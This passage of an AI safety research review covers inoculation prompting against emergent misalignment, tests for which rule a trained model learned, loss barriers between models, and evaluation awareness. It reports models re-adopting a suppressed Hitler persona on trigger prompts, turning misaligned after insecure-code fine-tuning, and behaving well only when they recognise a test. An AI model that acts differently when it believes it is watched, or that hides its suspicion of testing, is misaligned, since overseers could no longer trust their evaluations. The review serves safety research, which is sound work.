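An inoculated model may have learned to misbehave only when asked, but its training data don't specify which prompts count as asking. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on a dataset that can give GPT-4.1 the persona of Hitler. Without inoculation, models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the format of the training data. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs when there was no instruction at test time. Restoring the instruction brought the persona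 back in nearly 100% of answers. In some runs, "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought it back, though less consistently.

Training a model on its own outputs reduces misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the request kept in the prompt. When they repeated the request at test time, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, against 21.6% for a version trained on another model's wrong answers. Including reasoning in the training answers may help too. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on ordinary wrong answers and 3.1% after training on answers that included reasoning. The rate was 6.3% after training on those same answers with the reasoning removed, so the reasoning accounts for only a small part of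 the drop.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when their internal representations are closer to those of the inoculation context. To find risky prompts, a team could rank its usual system prompts by this distance and test the closest ones first.

A more direct repair is to show the model how to behave when nobody asks for the bad behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied data in which only 5% of examples were free of the unwanted trait. They paired these clean examples with varied ordinary prompts, repeated them to make up 25% of training, and kept the inoculation prompt on the other examples. In all six set-ups, models trained this way showed the unwanted trait less often under ordinary prompts than models trained with standard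 inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three set-ups with harmful advice.

The clean examples work for the same reason as the disputed strings in the bracket task. A model that always misbehaves gets them wrong, while one that misbehaves only on request gets them right. Mistaking a bad example for a clean one therefore substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while giving a clean example the inoculation prompt did little harm, so a team with an imperfect filter should treat an example as clean only when it is confident.

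Inoculation also fails when no prompt can bring out the behaviour beforehand, because the model refuses, lacks the ability or doesn't follow instructions. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a small set of extra weights. They train these weights to produce only the unwanted trait, then freeze them while a second set learns from the mixed data, and finally discard the first set. This method suppressed hate speech that a safety-trained model had refused to produce on request, whereas prompting failed to suppress it. It also left fewer unexpected triggers. Across nine set-ups, the adapters gave the best average trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the uncertainty was too large to say how much better they were.

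A KL penalty did worst overall in that comparison. One of the wanted traits was speaking French, which the model was supposed to carry over to new prompts, and the penalty discourages changes outside the task. It suits a team that wants nothing the model learns to spread beyond the task, while inoculation is a better fit if some of it should.

Another version of inoculation prompting prepares the model before fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a quarantine context, marked by an invented token. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. Ordinary inoculation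 prompting reduced risky advice further and did about as well on broader misalignment.

The invented token didn't confine the behaviour either. Telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and higher with 1.8 billion, so adding documents could also make things worse. But in reinforcement learning that rewarded only dangerous advice, the most varied set of documents kept misalignment low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. Teams using either method with reinforcement learning should therefore check each run separately.

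### Choosing a method

If a team can produce and correctly label inputs on which the intended solution and its rivals give different outputs, it should add some to the training data and hold out the rest for testing. The team doesn't need a theory of which solution is simpler. The proportion of these inputs needed in the training data varies by task, so the team should increase it until models trained with different seeds all behave as intended on the held-out inputs.

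A team that has a simulator and a trustworthy reward, but doesn't know what proxy goals its agent might learn, can use a regret-based algorithm to search for situations that expose those goals. The team should first check that the algorithm can create unusual situations and estimate the best possible reward in them. If the algorithm can't estimate that reward, random levels may work better.

Inoculation suits a team that can describe the unwanted behaviour but can't remove it from the data. Any clean examples should appear under ordinary prompts. Patterning suits a team that knows both rival solutions and can train a model of each, but has no example that separates them. So far, patterning is practical only for small models.

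None of these methods can easily favour an honest reporter over one that predicts what people would say. People can't reliably label or reward answers to the questions on which the two differ, and patterning would require measuring an honest reporter. An inoculation prompt could ask for the answer a person would give, but if every training answer is one a person would give, the data contains no examples of how an honest answer would differ.

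## Checking which solution was learned

Training loss and ordinary test accuracy can't show which solution a network has learned, because different solutions can score about equally well on both. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR10 images, 60% of which contained a small box whose position indicated the label. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes, using several methods. Two of the methods gave similar accuracy on new images without boxes (75.7% and 74.1%), but when boxes were added in random positions, accuracy was 23.6% for the first and 73.4% for the second. The first network still relied on the box, which could be detected only by testing it on images where the box and the object indicated different labels.

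### Inputs on which the rules disagree

The easiest check is to build such inputs and run the model on them. If the team is judging a training method and not just one model, it should repeat the check on several models trained with different seeds.

In the classic example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same sentence pairs to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On ordinary test pairs, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

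A model can do well on this task by taking a shortcut and answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The shortcut fails when subject and object swap places, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across seeds, while guessing would have given 50%. Picking the best seed would have helped, but that model still got about a third of these pairs wrong.

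A good test also includes cases where the shortcut gives the right answer. Without them, a model that always answered no would get a perfect score. The bracket test has this weakness, because every disputed string is False under the nested rule. Li and colleagues found that models tended to label these strings False early in training, probably because the False training strings were more varied. Testing on unusually deep nested strings too would help to distinguish models that learned the nested rule from models that reject anything unfamiliar.

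An average score can hide the rule a model follows. The bracket models that judged strings by their first symbol scored about 55% on the disputed strings because about 55% of those strings begin with a closing bracket. That score is close to what guessing would give, but the models gave nearly identical answers string by string, which random guessing would not produce.

A few clean runs are weak evidence that a training method is reliable. If a fraction p of runs learn the wrong rule, the chance that n runs all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.26 and n = 10, that is about 5%, so ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of about a quarter. A team that plans to release a particular model must also test that model, since models from other runs may have learned a different rule. A model that passes gives the intended answers on inputs like those in the test, but it may still have learned a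 rule that nobody thought of and that gives the same answers on those inputs.

### Does the seed matter less in larger models?

Larger models often vary less between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models 80 times each and retrained them on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The versions with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, one of which never learned to give a valid answer. The versions with 1.5 billion weights all learned the answer format. However, this experiment tested whether a model acquires a skill, not which of two rules it follows.

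*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models' predictions became more alike across seeds late in training, while smaller models' predictions never did. Predictions converged more slowly and less reliably for rare words than for common ones. Rival rules often differ on rare inputs, so agreement on average text is only weak evidence that models learned the same rule.

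Emergent misalignment provides a test at much larger scale. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code, using two seeds for each model. Two models became significantly more misaligned on both seeds, three on only one, and seven on neither. The two consistent models each had more than 200 billion weights, so in this study larger models learned the unwanted solution more reliably.

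The split between seeds is less sharp than it looks from these counts. On a ten-point scale, the insecure version of Llama-3.1-70B was 0.99 points worse on the seed that didn't count as misaligned, while a gap of 1.02 points did count for Qwen3-235B. In five of the seven affected runs, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the coding skill and no significant misalignment, but the timing varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed but at step 12 with the other, when the model had learned only 75% of the skill. A stopping point chosen on one run may therefore be too late for another.

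Researchers can easily mistake differences between seeds for the effect of a new method. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions had a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points, but the variation from changing only the seed was roughly twice as large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found the same problem in the safety scores of models fine-tuned on identical data.

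When training runs with different seeds learn different solutions, the training data may be the cause. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found that complex sentences led language models to learn grammatical rules, while simpler ones led them to learn shortcuts based on word order. Data of intermediate complexity and variety gave inconsistent results across seeds. A team that sees such inconsistency may do better to change the data than to keep trying new seeds.

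### Looking for a barrier between two models

Once a team has two trained models, it can test whether they share a basin without any more training. It mixes their weights in varying proportions,

w(α) = αw_A + (1 − α)w_B

and measures the loss at several values of α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the largest value of

L(w(α)) − [αL(w_A) + (1 − α)L(w_B)]

A barrier near zero means that the loss stays low all along the straight line between the models.

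Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did this with the 100 BERT models. They compared the five that relied least on the word-overlap shortcut with the five that relied on it most. Models within each group were well connected, but there were barriers between the groups, even though the loss was measured on ordinary sentence pairs. When they sorted all the models into two clusters by the barriers between them, a model's cluster predicted its use of the shortcut far better than its sharpness did. In a similar experiment on recognising paraphrased questions, models deep inside a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, so longer training probably wouldn't have moved them out of it.

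Models in the basin that avoided the word-overlap shortcut were more likely to use a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every clause inside it. Under this assumption, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". Finding a barrier between two strategies therefore doesn't show that either is the intended one.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models with a barrier between them must rely on different features of the input, once one has allowed for symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function the same. They proved this for a simplified network with one hidden layer, and their experiments on larger networks support it. Two of the toy models from earlier sections show how the check can mislead:

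- **Different rules, no barrier.** In the linear model with correct answer 5, the solutions (1, 2) and (5, 0) predict 1 and 5 on the new input (1, 0). The point halfway between them, (3, 1), also fits the training example perfectly.
- **Same rule, a barrier.** With the loss ½(ab − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is ½.

Later work has made barriers between separately trained models harder to interpret. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that accounting for more of a transformer's symmetries can shrink or remove a barrier. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that making networks wider improves the models halfway between two trained networks, even without matching their neurons. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes narrow networks in which different optimisers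 provably reach solutions with a barrier between them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) found that even when the loss stays low between two solutions, curvature can rise between them, which tends to confine SGD to one end.

The check is therefore most informative for fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, such as the BERT models, which Juneja and colleagues found already had aligned neurons. It is also useful after an attempt to remove a shortcut. In the box experiments, fine-tuning at a low or medium learning rate usually left the network still reliant on the box and connected to the original network by a line of low loss. The method that worked added two terms to the loss. One raised the loss on the original data at points between the old and new weights, and the other made the network represent images similarly with and without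 the box. If no barrier separates a supposedly repaired model from the faulty one, the team should suspect that the repair was superficial and test more inputs.

### Predicting behaviour from inside the model

Looking inside a model takes more skilled work, but it may reveal problems on untested inputs. Li and colleagues tried to predict each bracket model's answers to the disputed strings from its attention patterns on familiar ones. They looked for attention heads that track where a string breaks the nesting.

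Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nested answer to most of the disputed strings. The absence of a head was weaker evidence, because about a third of the models that favoured the nested answer had none.

They also tested predictions on models left out when fitting the predictor. The scores below give the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen nested model above a randomly chosen other one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

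| Information used | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | **0.95** | 0.54 |

A model's internals can help predict which rule it learned, within limits. When the predictor had already seen models with the same number of layers and weight decay, those settings alone predicted the rule better than the internals did. For unfamiliar settings, only the internals helped, and the predictor still made many mistakes, with a score of about 0.75. The method also needs a large set of models whose behaviour is already known, which nobody has for a frontier language model.

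Researchers usually test an explanation of a network by disabling the relevant part and seeing what changes. This can mislead as well, because a part that seems unimportant on familiar inputs may matter on unfamiliar ones. Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often greatly changed the answers to disputed strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

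Interpretability can therefore show that a model represents a feature, and sometimes that its answers on the tested inputs depend on that feature, but this may not identify the rule the model learned. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that might choose grammatical gender from a person's profession or from direct information about gender. Repeated experiments can support both explanations, and deciding between them requires inputs on which the two rules would produce different translations. Interpretability is probably most useful at present for suggesting rival rules that the designers missed and can then test. They have reason to look for such rules if the local volume is unusually small, or if bad behaviour appears when they scale up the fine-tuned weights or remove a penalty.

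### Models that recognise tests

A model might learn to behave as intended only when it seems to be in a test. It would then pass every test it recognised, however well the designers chose the inputs. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and it doesn't by itself mean that a model is deceptive. But *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

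Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it takes a situation to be real. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. They can't correct for this without knowing how many tests the model recognised, which is hard to measure.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested isn't enough to measure its awareness of tests, because it may not voice that awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness but didn't always put it into words. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo warned that the model could be less aware of the tests or could just be showing its awareness less.

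OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh the absence of failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

Testers can make tests more realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in Petri, the standard tool AISI built it on. More realistic tests are worth building, but, as with the counts above, testers can't detect suspicion that leaves no visible trace.

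Evidence from a model's internals depends less on what the model reveals. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internals indicated that the model was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the internals suggested the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Testers can use such measurements to decide which results to distrust, but not to determine what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

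The barrier check doesn't depend on whether a model can detect a test, since it only measures the loss on ordinary data. But to interpret the result, a team would need a comparable model already known to behave the same way in tests and in real use.
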